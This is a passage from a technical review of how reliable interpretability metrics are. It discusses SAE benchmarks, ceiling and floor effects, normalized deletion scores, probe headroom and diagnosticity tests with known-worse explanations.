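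It is uncertain how far the synthetic results apply to real SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their data reproduce several known patterns, such as Matryoshka SAEs finding good features despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstruct well but find worse features. But the evidence for some of these patterns comes from SAEBench scores, so using the synthetic data to judge SAEBench is partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that every synthetic feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of every concept in a language model, and that nobody knows how many features would be realistic or how strongly they should correlate.

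### What sae-probes does differently

The sae-probes metric comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether classifiers built on SAE features beat ordinary ones and found that, on average, they did not. Chanin credits the metric's reliability to its use of 113 datasets instead of five and to choosing the regularization strength by cross-validation. Regularization penalizes large weights to keep a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Cross-validation tries several strengths and keeps the one that works best on held-out examples.

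"Cross-validation" is a loose description, because Kantamneni and colleagues used it only for datasets of up to 128 training examples. For larger datasets they used a single split, holding out 20 per cent of the data. In their normal setting, which the *SAE Probes Benchmark* software recommends for standard use, they trained on up to 1,024 examples, so most datasets probably get the single split.

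If the noise were independent and equally large on each dataset, going from five to 113 datasets would reduce the metric's noise nearly fivefold. On the 65,000-feature SAE, the standard deviation with one feature fell from 0.009 to 0.001, but on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.003 for both metrics. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found their probing scores "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets.

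Regularization probably matters little with one feature, because there are no other weights to balance, so the larger collection of datasets is the more likely cause of the improvement in that case. Among other differences between the two metrics, SAEBench's original version averages each feature over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token. Measuring how much each change contributes would require varying them one at a time.

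Even sae-probes does not measure the quality of an SAE's decoder. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder stores the direction that each feature adds back to the model's activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder of one SAE so that features had the wrong directions. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and autointerp at 0.790, while sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857. RAVEL disentangle fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to −0.002. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is slightly smaller than its minimum reliable difference for three runs if the published margins are standard deviations. Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, but a researcher who does so still needs RAVEL or a reconstruction metric to notice a broken decoder.

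## Ceilings, floors and the range in which a score can vary

A metric can hardly distinguish methods whose scores are all close to the same end of its range. This is called a ceiling effect when the scores are near the highest attainable value and a floor effect when they are near the lowest. TPP scores, for example, can be so close to zero that noise obscures them. Even the highest score need not mean a good explanation, since a method that returns the same explanation for every input gets a perfect score for stability.

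### What a cap does to reliability

Suppose four methods have true scores of 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15 on a scale with no upper limit. Their mean is 1.00 and their squared deviations add up to 0.05, so the variance between methods is 0.05/3 = 0.0167. With a noise variance of 0.01, reliability is 0.0167/0.0267 = 0.63. If the scale stops at 1, the true scores become 0.85, 0.95, 1 and 1. The squared deviations now add up to 0.015, the variance falls to 0.005, and reliability with the same noise is 0.005/0.015 = 0.33.

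Noise often shrinks near a cap too, because it cannot push a score above the cap. If the cap applies to each noisy score instead of to the true scores, the average noise variance in this example falls from 0.01 to 0.0041. The variance between the methods' averages is then 0.0045, and reliability is 0.53. Nearly all the loss of discriminating power is among the best methods. Separating the top two takes over three times as many runs as without the cap, but separating the bottom two takes only about 4 per cent more.

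Accuracy scores behave similarly. If a method is right on a share *s* of *n* inputs, the score's noise variance is *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, which approaches zero as *s* approaches 1. A gap of 0.01 is therefore easier to detect between 0.98 and 0.99 than between 0.60 and 0.61. But as accuracy nears 1, the gap between methods usually shrinks faster than the noise. If one method's odds of being right are 20 per cent higher than another's, the gap is about 0.046 when both are right about half the time and 0.004 when both are right about 98 per cent of the time. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 13 times as many inputs.

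In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models graded emotional-support conversations and disagreed most about those with middling scores. The researchers suggest that the quality of middling conversations is more debatable, but graders also have less room to disagree near the ends of a ten-point scale.

### Limits that differ from one model to the next

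The highest attainable score is often lower than the number at the end of the scale. Studies that work out the attainable range of an explanation metric seem to be rare, but Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, did so for the deletion curve. They begin with two linear models that take four features, all present, and output 1.0. For a linear model the correct explanation is simply the list of weights, so we know the right order in which to delete the features:

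| Weights | Drop after each deletion | AOPC in the right order | Lowest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

This version averages over the four deletions and leaves out the starting point. A perfect explanation scores worse for the first model only because that model spreads its weight over more features.

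Interactions between features also change the highest and lowest possible scores. In a third model, either of two features is enough to contribute 0.7, and either of two others is enough to contribute 0.3. Deleting only one feature of a pair therefore changes nothing, and no order scores above 0.60. In a fourth model, each contribution needs both features of its pair, so deleting either one removes it. No order scores below 0.65 in this model, so even its worst explanation scores higher than the best explanation of the third model.

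The limits vary for trained networks as well. Edin and colleagues took restaurant and shop reviews of up to 12 words from the site Yelp and tried every deletion order. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw AOPC scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

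$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Longer texts have too many orders to try them all, so the researchers used beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000. With five candidates, a text of 100 words took about a minute on a fast graphics processor.

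Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. The rank correlation between raw and rescaled scores was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods, but as low as 0.25 for models. This pattern holds in nine of the ten comparisons by Edin and colleagues, although they write that it holds on all datasets. The exception is sufficiency on a set of sentence pairs, where the models kept the same order.

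The method rankings are stable partly because, for one model and one input, the formula subtracts the same floor from every method's score and divides by the same range, which cannot change their order. The order of the averages can change only because rescaling gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Rescaling also doesn't restore discriminating power on an input, because it multiplies the noise and the gaps between scores by the same factor.

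The upper limit is the best score that any deletion order can get, and a perfectly faithful explanation may score lower. The two scores are the same for the linear models, but in a trained network the best order may score highly because the network reacts oddly to half-deleted sentences. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a rescaled score of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' assumptions fit the second model badly. It may also be that no faithful explanation of that model could get near the limit.

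Longer texts also narrow the range of scores. Suppose a prediction depends on a single word, and deleting it lowers the model's confidence by 0.8. In a five-word review, a method that ranks this word first has an AOPC of 0.80, and one that ranks it third has 0.48. In a 100-word review, the same two ranks give 0.800 and 0.784. A metric can therefore look saturated on long texts even when the methods differ in which word they rank first.

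### The choice of floor

Some metrics already have a floor and a ceiling in their formula. The faithfulness score for circuits sets the fully altered model at 0 and the intact model at 1. Loss recovered, a common score for SAEs, does the same with the model's error in predicting the next token. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

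where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them.

Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that nearly any SAE looks good by comparison. If the normal loss is 3.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, two SAEs with losses of 3.2 and 3.4 recover 97.8 and 95.6 per cent. If average activations replace the zeros and give a loss of 5.0, the same SAEs recover 90 and 80 per cent. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports 98.2 per cent for an SAE with 16 million features, and warns that even very poor explanations can score highly on this measure. It prefers to measure how much computing power it would take to train a language model with the same loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that percentages based on zeros and on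 averages are not comparable. Changing the floor from zeros to averages widens the gap between the two SAEs' scores, but the noise grows in the same proportion, so the difference is no easier to detect.

A floor too close to the ceiling causes the opposite problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that when researchers copy activations from one prompt into another and measure how much of the behaviour carries over, the score's denominator, which is the difference between the two prompts' outputs, can be close to zero. If that difference is only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the measured effect moves the score by 0.5. Scores can also go well above 1 or below 0. Cutting them off at 1 would create the ceiling effect of the four-method example.

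Researchers can also measure the limits by experiment. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether attributions for open language models can stand in for those of closed ones, and measures agreement as the squared correlation between two models' attributions. To find the floor, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among comparable sentences, which reduced average agreement from 0.404 to 0.017. To find the ceiling, they ran every model five times. If one model's attributions correlate at ρ₁ between repeat runs and another's at ρ₂, noise alone limits the squared correlation between the two models to ρ₁ρ₂. The lowest ceiling was 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913. Dividing each score by its ceiling raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

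### Headroom in probing

The most explicit treatment of floors and ceilings concerns probes, which are simple predictors trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. Researchers take a probe's success as evidence that the model represents that quantity. The usual score is *R*², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that an *R*² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, because simple features of the input may predict the quantity almost as well.

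Let *T* be the quantity, *I* the full input, and *O* a restricted part or summary of the input that the researcher chooses in advance. Then

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)} \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The floor is the best *R*² that anyone could get from *O*, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could get from *I*. A bad probe can score below the floor, but only a score above it is evidence that the model has extracted something more than *O* provides. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

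$$U_H = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 scientific studies. Each study has a reported effect and a sampling variance, the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The true effects also vary from study to study by a hidden amount, which the model has to infer to weight the studies correctly. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variance. The floor is how well the target can be predicted from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is how well it can be predicted when the reported effects are used too. Garg could compute both limits exactly because he or she generated the data.

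The models were then given data in which sampling variance dominated, unlike in training. For the largest model the results were:

| Data | Probe *R*² | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.64 | 0.012 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.092 | 0.466 | 0.374 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered (0.64 − 0.012)/0.809 = 0.78 of the headroom on the original data and (0.40 − 0.092)/0.374 = 0.82 on the shifted data. This rise is too small to count as an improvement, since the headroom itself varied by about 0.017 between random seeds. The raw score fell by more than a third, but even an ideal predictor could have reached only 0.466 on the shifted data, so the fall is not evidence that the model's representation broke down.

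Garg distinguishes two ways headroom can disappear. The floor rises when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, and the ceiling falls when the input reveals little about that quantity. Here the lower ceiling accounts for about four-fifths of the lost headroom.

This result is about what the activations contain, not how well the model uses that information. The model's prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold on the shifted data. It had been within 3 per cent of the error of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variance, but it rose to more than twice that estimator's error. Part of the wider gap is unavoidable because the hidden variance is harder to infer from the new data, but Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without knowing the variance.

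### Four probing studies against a floor

Garg also revisited four well-known studies of language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of places. Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the board. Marks and Tegmark found directions in activations that separate true statements from false ones, and Chen, Wu and colleagues read users' attributes from conversations.

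For places, statements and conversations, the floor is the score of a predictor that sees only fragments of the text, such as short runs of letters. For Othello, it is the score of a predictor that knows who placed each disc but never works out which discs have since been flipped. Some of the results are as follows, with *R*² for places and accuracy for the rest:

| Target | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
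|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
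| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The evidence for a world map holds up, but the evidence for a map of New York doesn't, because names there often contain a borough or a street number, and spelling alone predicts location about as well. The Othello model does keep track of flips, but a linear probe can read them only when it labels discs relative to the player whose turn it is. The results for user attributes don't show whether the probed model represents them. Language models wrote those conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so a probe could predict the attribute from the words alone.

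The shares in the last column are approximate, mainly because the ceiling is usually unknown. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the other three studies it is unknown, and Garg sets it to 1. If the true ceiling for places worldwide were 0.95, the share would be 0.30/0.34 = 0.88 instead of 0.77. A better text-only predictor would raise the floor, and if it reached 0.75, the share would fall to 0.64. The share is also very unstable when there is little headroom. For education the headroom is about 0.03, so a change of 0.01 in the probe's accuracy moves the share by about a third. In such cases Garg compares the probe directly with the floor, which doesn't require a ceiling.

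### Scores that bunch together below the maximum

Methods can become indistinguishable a long way from a perfect score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 benchmarks for language models. These benchmarks measure what models can do, not how good explanations are, but the same calculation works for any set of scores with known noise. Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

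$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $SE_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when all five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to $SE_\Delta$. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

In the leaderboard data, the top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. The standard error was 0.034, so *R* = 0.010/0.034 = 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose questions are regularly replaced, the top five were within 1.1 percentage points of each other at about 79 per cent, and the index is 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench case stagnation, because the models had plenty of room to improve. The index alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the level of the scores affects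 it only through the standard error, which is smaller near 100 per cent. Scores that are close enough together give a high index at any level.

Akhtar and colleagues' standard errors are much larger than usual because their formula uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. They do this so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. With the ordinary formula, the index would be 0.14 for MATH-500 and 0.70 for LiveBench. When they tried ordinary standard errors on all 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from "very low" to "very high".

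The index is also unreliable with ordinary standard errors, because it compares the highest and lowest scores in a group. The scores of five equally good models would typically span 2.3 standard deviations of a single score, or 1.6 standard errors of a difference. That gives an index of about 0.07, which suggests good discrimination even though the models are equally good. The MATH-500 gap is 1.4 ordinary standard errors, less than chance would typically produce among five equally good models tested independently.

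It is therefore better to measure an explanation metric's noise by repeated scoring and compare the spread in scores between SAEs with the spread that chance would produce. Suppose five SAEs have autointerp scores from 0.838 to 0.845, and the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.004. The scores of five identical SAEs would typically span 2.3 × 0.004 = 0.009, so a spread of 0.007 is no evidence that the SAEs differ. The index would be 0.22, which is in the band that Akhtar and colleagues call low saturation.

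### How to check a metric for ceiling and floor effects

The simplest check is to count, separately for each method, how many individual scores are at or very near a limit. The average alone may not show them. A mean of 0.80 may come from scores scattered around 0.80, or from 80 per cent of inputs scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0. In the second case, most inputs may have no room for improvement, even though the average looks far from the ceiling.

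The next check is to compare the spread of the best few methods with the noise, as in the SAE example. The spread alone can mislead, because even a small spread can exceed the noise. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), RAVEL's disentangle score stays between 0.49 and 0.50 for SAEs whose absorption scores differ greatly. The minimum reliable difference for this score was only 0.004 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so if the noise is similar here, some of these differences are real. They may still not be informative, because an edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5, the average of about 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for leaving others alone. The two component scores would show whether this happened.

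A researcher can find where on the scale a metric stops separating methods by plotting variance against the mean score. For each input, the researcher calculates the methods' mean score, the variance between methods, and the noise variance, which is the variance between repeated scorings of the same explanation. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the variance cannot exceed *m*(1 − *m*), so both variances must shrink towards the ends of the scale. A ceiling effect is present if the variance between methods falls faster than the noise variance as the mean approaches 1. If the two fall together, the metric may still separate methods near the top. If the variance between methods is low across the whole scale, the methods may be alike, and a ceiling or floor is probably not the cause.

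The last check is to find which inputs separate the methods at all. Metrics that record only whether a prediction flips, for example, can tie on most inputs. Suppose two methods tie on 900 of 1,000 images and differ by an average of 0.20 on the other 100. Averaged over all 1,000, the gap is only 0.02. Leaving out the ties makes the gap ten times as large but hardly changes the strength of the evidence, because the tied images contributed almost no noise. To gain discriminating power, the researcher needs more images like the 100. They should choose these with one set of scores and compare the methods on another, because some images chosen for large differences will have differed only through noise.

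## Tests with explanations known to be worse

Psychologists check a new depression questionnaire by giving it to people with and without a diagnosis of depression. If the diagnosed group doesn't score higher, the questionnaire has failed. This check, called known-groups validation, works even though nobody knows exactly how depressed any one person is.

Researchers can test an interpretability metric by constructing pairs of explanations in which one is worse by design and counting how often the metric gives that one the worse score. Chanin's SAE with a shuffled decoder was one such case.

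### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues turned the idea into a number. Write *u* ≻ *v* if explanation *u* is more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻_F *v* if the metric *F* gives *u* the better score. The diagnosticity of the metric is then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

To estimate it, researchers collect a set *Z* of such pairs and calculate the share on which the metric is right:

$$D(F) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbb{1}(u \succ_F v)$$

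The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

For a real network, nobody can guarantee that *u* is the better explanation in every pair. Chan and colleagues therefore only require it to be better with a probability above 1 − ε, and call the result ε-diagnosticity:

$$D_\varepsilon(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid P(u \succ v) > 1 - \varepsilon)$$

This differs from the true diagnosticity by at most ε. To see why, suppose *u* is better with a probability of exactly 1 − ε, and let *q* be the probability that the metric prefers *u* when *u* is not better. Then

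$$D_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon q = D + \varepsilon(q - D)$$

Since *q* and *D* are probabilities, *q* − *D* lies between −1 and 1, so the error cannot exceed ε. For example, if 5 per cent of the pairs are the wrong way round and the metric is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of pair, the estimate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77.

The bound covers only mislabeled pairs. In the proof, *D* is the metric's success rate on pairs like those in *Z*, so if every pair in *Z* is easy, the estimate of *D* can be accurate without showing how well the metric performs on hard pairs.

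### Six metrics against random scores

Chan and colleagues made the worse explanation in each pair by giving every token a random score between 0 and 1. They made the better one with a method picked at random from six: LIME, word omission (which scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls without it), and two versions each of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The texts came from three collections: single sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews and news articles. The classifiers were BERT, which is a transformer, and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). Each combination of text collection and classifier had 8,000 pairs.

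Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they tested four metrics:

- **Most-informative-token flip** is 1 if deleting the top-ranked token changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
- **Fraction-of-tokens flip** is the smallest share of tokens, deleted in order of importance, that changes the class.
- **Importance correlation** compares each token's importance with the model's confidence after deleting that token.
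- **Monotonicity** adds tokens from least to most important and correlates their importance with the model's confidence.

These are the diagnosticities in per cent, averaged over the three collections, with the average number of times the model has to run for each explanation:

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
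| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Fraction-of-tokens flip | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Importance correlation | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Most-informative-token flip | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is reasonable, but more because the two metrics take little compute than because they are clearly the most diagnostic. Each average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and on the CNN the top three metrics are within 0.7 points of each other.

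Even comprehensiveness failed to rate the real explanation higher than random scores in nearly a quarter of pairs. The count doesn't show whether the metric was wrong in those cases or the method had explained the text badly.

### Ties counted as failures

The most-informative-token flip has a diagnosticity of 8.1 per cent because the two explanations it compares nearly always tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score 0. The low figure therefore does not mean that the metric usually scores the random explanation higher. Chan and colleagues note that the metric does not distinguish between up to 86 per cent of explanations.

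Suppose deleting the top word flips the class 12 per cent of the time for a real method and 3 per cent of the time for random scores, independently. The real method then wins 11.6 per cent of pairs, loses 2.6 per cent and ties on the rest. The metric's diagnosticity is only 0.116, but when just one of the two deletions flips the class, it is the real method's 82 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 texts, the difference between 12 and 3 per cent is more than seven standard errors. The metric would therefore be nearly useless for judging a single explanation, but its average over many texts would reliably distinguish the method from random scores.

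Chan and colleagues don't report wins, ties and losses separately, so we can't tell whether their flip metric is like this one. Published diagnosticities should be reported with all three counts, because 0.50 is the chance level only for a metric that never ties.

### Whether the test is partly circular

Two of the six methods that supplied the better explanations, LIME and word omission, remove or alter words and observe how the output changes. The metrics do much the same thing, so some of their agreement with these two methods comes from that similarity.

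Importance correlation is the clearest case. Word omission scores each word by how much the model's confidence falls when that word is deleted, and importance correlation then correlates those scores with the confidence after the same deletions. By the published formula, word omission always gets a perfect 1, so random scores cannot beat it. No explanation can beat word omission on a metric that deletes only one word either, because word omission ranks first the word whose deletion lowers confidence most. Both results would hold even if deletion were a very poor guide to what the model relies on.

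The result is only partly circular. LIME and word omission supplied about a third of the pairs. Even if comprehensiveness had rated the random explanation worse in all of them, its success rate on the rest would have to be (0.767 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.65 to give the average for BERT. It therefore rates gradient explanations, which don't depend on deleting words, above random ones at least 65 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 60 per cent for sufficiency, so most of the metrics' advantage over chance could remain without the circular pairs.

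Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, repeated the test with five methods based on gradients, attention or neuron activations, none of which deletes words. Comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of only 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349. It is unclear whether circularity explains these low figures, because the texts and some of the models differed from those in the original test, and the metrics counted any rise in confidence as a change of zero. If removing each explanation's words raises confidence, both explanations have a comprehensiveness of 0 and tie.

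As a remedy, Zhao and Aletras propose soft deletion, which blanks out random entries in each token's vector instead of removing whole words. For comprehensiveness, they blank out more entries in the more important tokens. This raised diagnosticity to 0.529 and 0.462. They conclude that the soft versions are more effective, but some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. A metric that returned random numbers would never tie and would score 0.50, which is higher than three of their four results.

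### Editing what a model knows

Random text is too implausible to serve as the bad explanation in a test of verbal explanations, unlike random scores in a test of attributions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore changed the model instead. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made two edited versions of a language model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no", but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. A metric's causal diagnosticity is how often it gives the higher score to the explanation that matches the edit.

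There were four tasks. Fact checking used questions like the one about Rihanna. The analogy task asked the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to…" after an edit that moved some countries' capitals. So the model could still use the fact that Paris is a city in France, but not the fact that it is the capital. Object counting swapped items between categories without changing the count. The multi-step task altered one fact in a chain of reasoning.

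The seven metrics were designed for written explanations:

- **Counterfactual edits** inserts a random word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.
- **Simulatability** is how much an explanation helps a second model predict the answer.
- **Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes** damage the model's written reasoning by cutting it short, replacing it with dots or inserting errors. The answer should change if the model really used the reasoning.
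- **Paraphrasing** rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged.
- **CC-SHAP** compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation.

CC-SHAP appears twice in the results because it can score both explanations given after an answer and reasoning written before it. The diagnosticities were as follows (Qwen-2.5-7B first, then Gemma-2-9B):

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
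|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
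| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, before answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava write that no metric exceeds 0.50 for every task and model, but Paraphrasing does so in all eight cases, although the difference is statistically significant in only five. The results are still poor overall. Filler tokens is right 82 per cent of the time on fact checking with one model and 28 per cent with the other, Gemma. This version of the metric compares continuous scores and should seldom tie, so a result that far below one half isn't noise, and the metric systematically rates the wrong explanation higher on Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting the reasoning short produces text so unfamiliar that the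 model's response has little to do with faithfulness. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots could have the same effect.

The near-zero rows again result from ties, because simulatability and counterfactual edits give only a few possible scores. When the researchers scored filler tokens by whether the answer changed, instead of by how much its probability changed, the metric's diagnosticity on Qwen's fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic. Continuous scores are also more usable for single explanations. But on object counting, switching to the continuous version of filler tokens only raised diagnosticity from 0.047 to 0.432, which is still below the 0.5 expected by chance.

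### How far to trust the edits

In the main experiments, the researchers edited the model by stating the new fact in the prompt. They also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. The two methods gave correlated results on Qwen's fact checking (0.91 across the metrics), and they infer that the choice of method matters little. But the correlation comes almost entirely from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score about zero with either method. Without those two metrics, the correlation is −0.37. Under MEMIT, the score for filler tokens falls from 0.824 to 0.459 and the score for early answering falls from 0.752 to 0.484, so the two highest scores on this task depend on how the model was edited. One possible reason is that when the new fact is in the prompt, the matching explanation repeats words the model has just read.

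The edits may also fail, which makes the labels wrong. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, assuming the faithful one would be more predictable. The explanation labeled faithful was more predictable in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. If half the labels are wrong and a metric is equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs, its measured diagnosticity will be 0.50 however accurate it is. The analogy column, which includes the highest figure in the table, is therefore hard to interpret.

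The multi-step task has only 200 questions, so a metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.56, about what paraphrasing scores in fact checking, would reach significance less than half the time. The lack of significant results on this task is therefore only weak evidence that the metrics fail at longer reasoning.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues tested image metrics with MetaQuantus, a framework that perturbs either the image or the network's weights, then generates the explanations again and scores them. It does not construct bad explanations directly. A minor perturbation leaves the predicted class unchanged, while a disruptive one changes it. For images, a minor perturbation adds noise of up to 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one adds up to 1.

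A good metric should barely respond to minor perturbations and respond strongly to disruptive ones. MetaQuantus measures this with four criteria, each between 0 and 1:

- **Score stability** is the average *p*-value from a Wilcoxon test that compares a metric's scores before and after minor perturbations. A low *p*-value means that chance would rarely produce such a consistent shift.
- **Score reactivity** is 1 minus the average *p*-value for disruptive perturbations.
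- **Rank stability** is the share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its rank after minor perturbations.
- **Rank reactivity** is the share of cases in which an explanation scores worse after disruptive perturbations.

The combined score is the plain average of the four. On ImageNet photographs, with one network and three explanation methods, Hedström and colleagues report these combined scores for two metrics from each of five categories:

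| Category | Better metric | Other metric |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping, 0.698 | Faithfulness Correlation, 0.480 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation, 0.697 | Random Logit, 0.604 |
| Complexity | Sparseness, 0.636 | Complexity, 0.562 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate, 0.615 | Max-Sensitivity, 0.610 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy, 0.580 | Pointing Game, 0.537 |

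Pixel-Flipping is the area under a deletion curve. Faithfulness Correlation, like Sensitivity-n, correlates the relevance of randomly deleted pixels with the change in output. Randomisation metrics test whether an explanation changes when the weights or the target class change, and complexity metrics measure how concentrated the relevance is. Robustness metrics measure how stable an explanation is under slight changes to the image. Localisation metrics test whether the relevance falls on the object.

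The localisation metrics reacted weakly to disruption, which Hedström and colleagues attribute to large objects. If the object fills most of the image, even scattered relevance will mostly fall on it. Supporting this, the metrics reacted more strongly on a dataset where the object's bounding box covers only a quarter of each image.

### Problems with the combined score

When a perturbation causes no systematic shift, *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. A metric whose scores fluctuate slightly but don't drift therefore gets about 0.5 for score stability, and only one whose scores don't change at all gets 1. If there is a systematic shift, using more images lowers the *p*-value and makes the same metric look less stable. For example, if the average shift is a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual shifts, the *p*-value is about 0.3 with 100 images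 and 0.002 with 1,000.

The equal weights cause another problem, which shows up when we set some of the published results, averaged over image and weight perturbations, beside two metrics that know nothing:

| Metric | Score stability | Score reactivity | Rank stability | Rank reactivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
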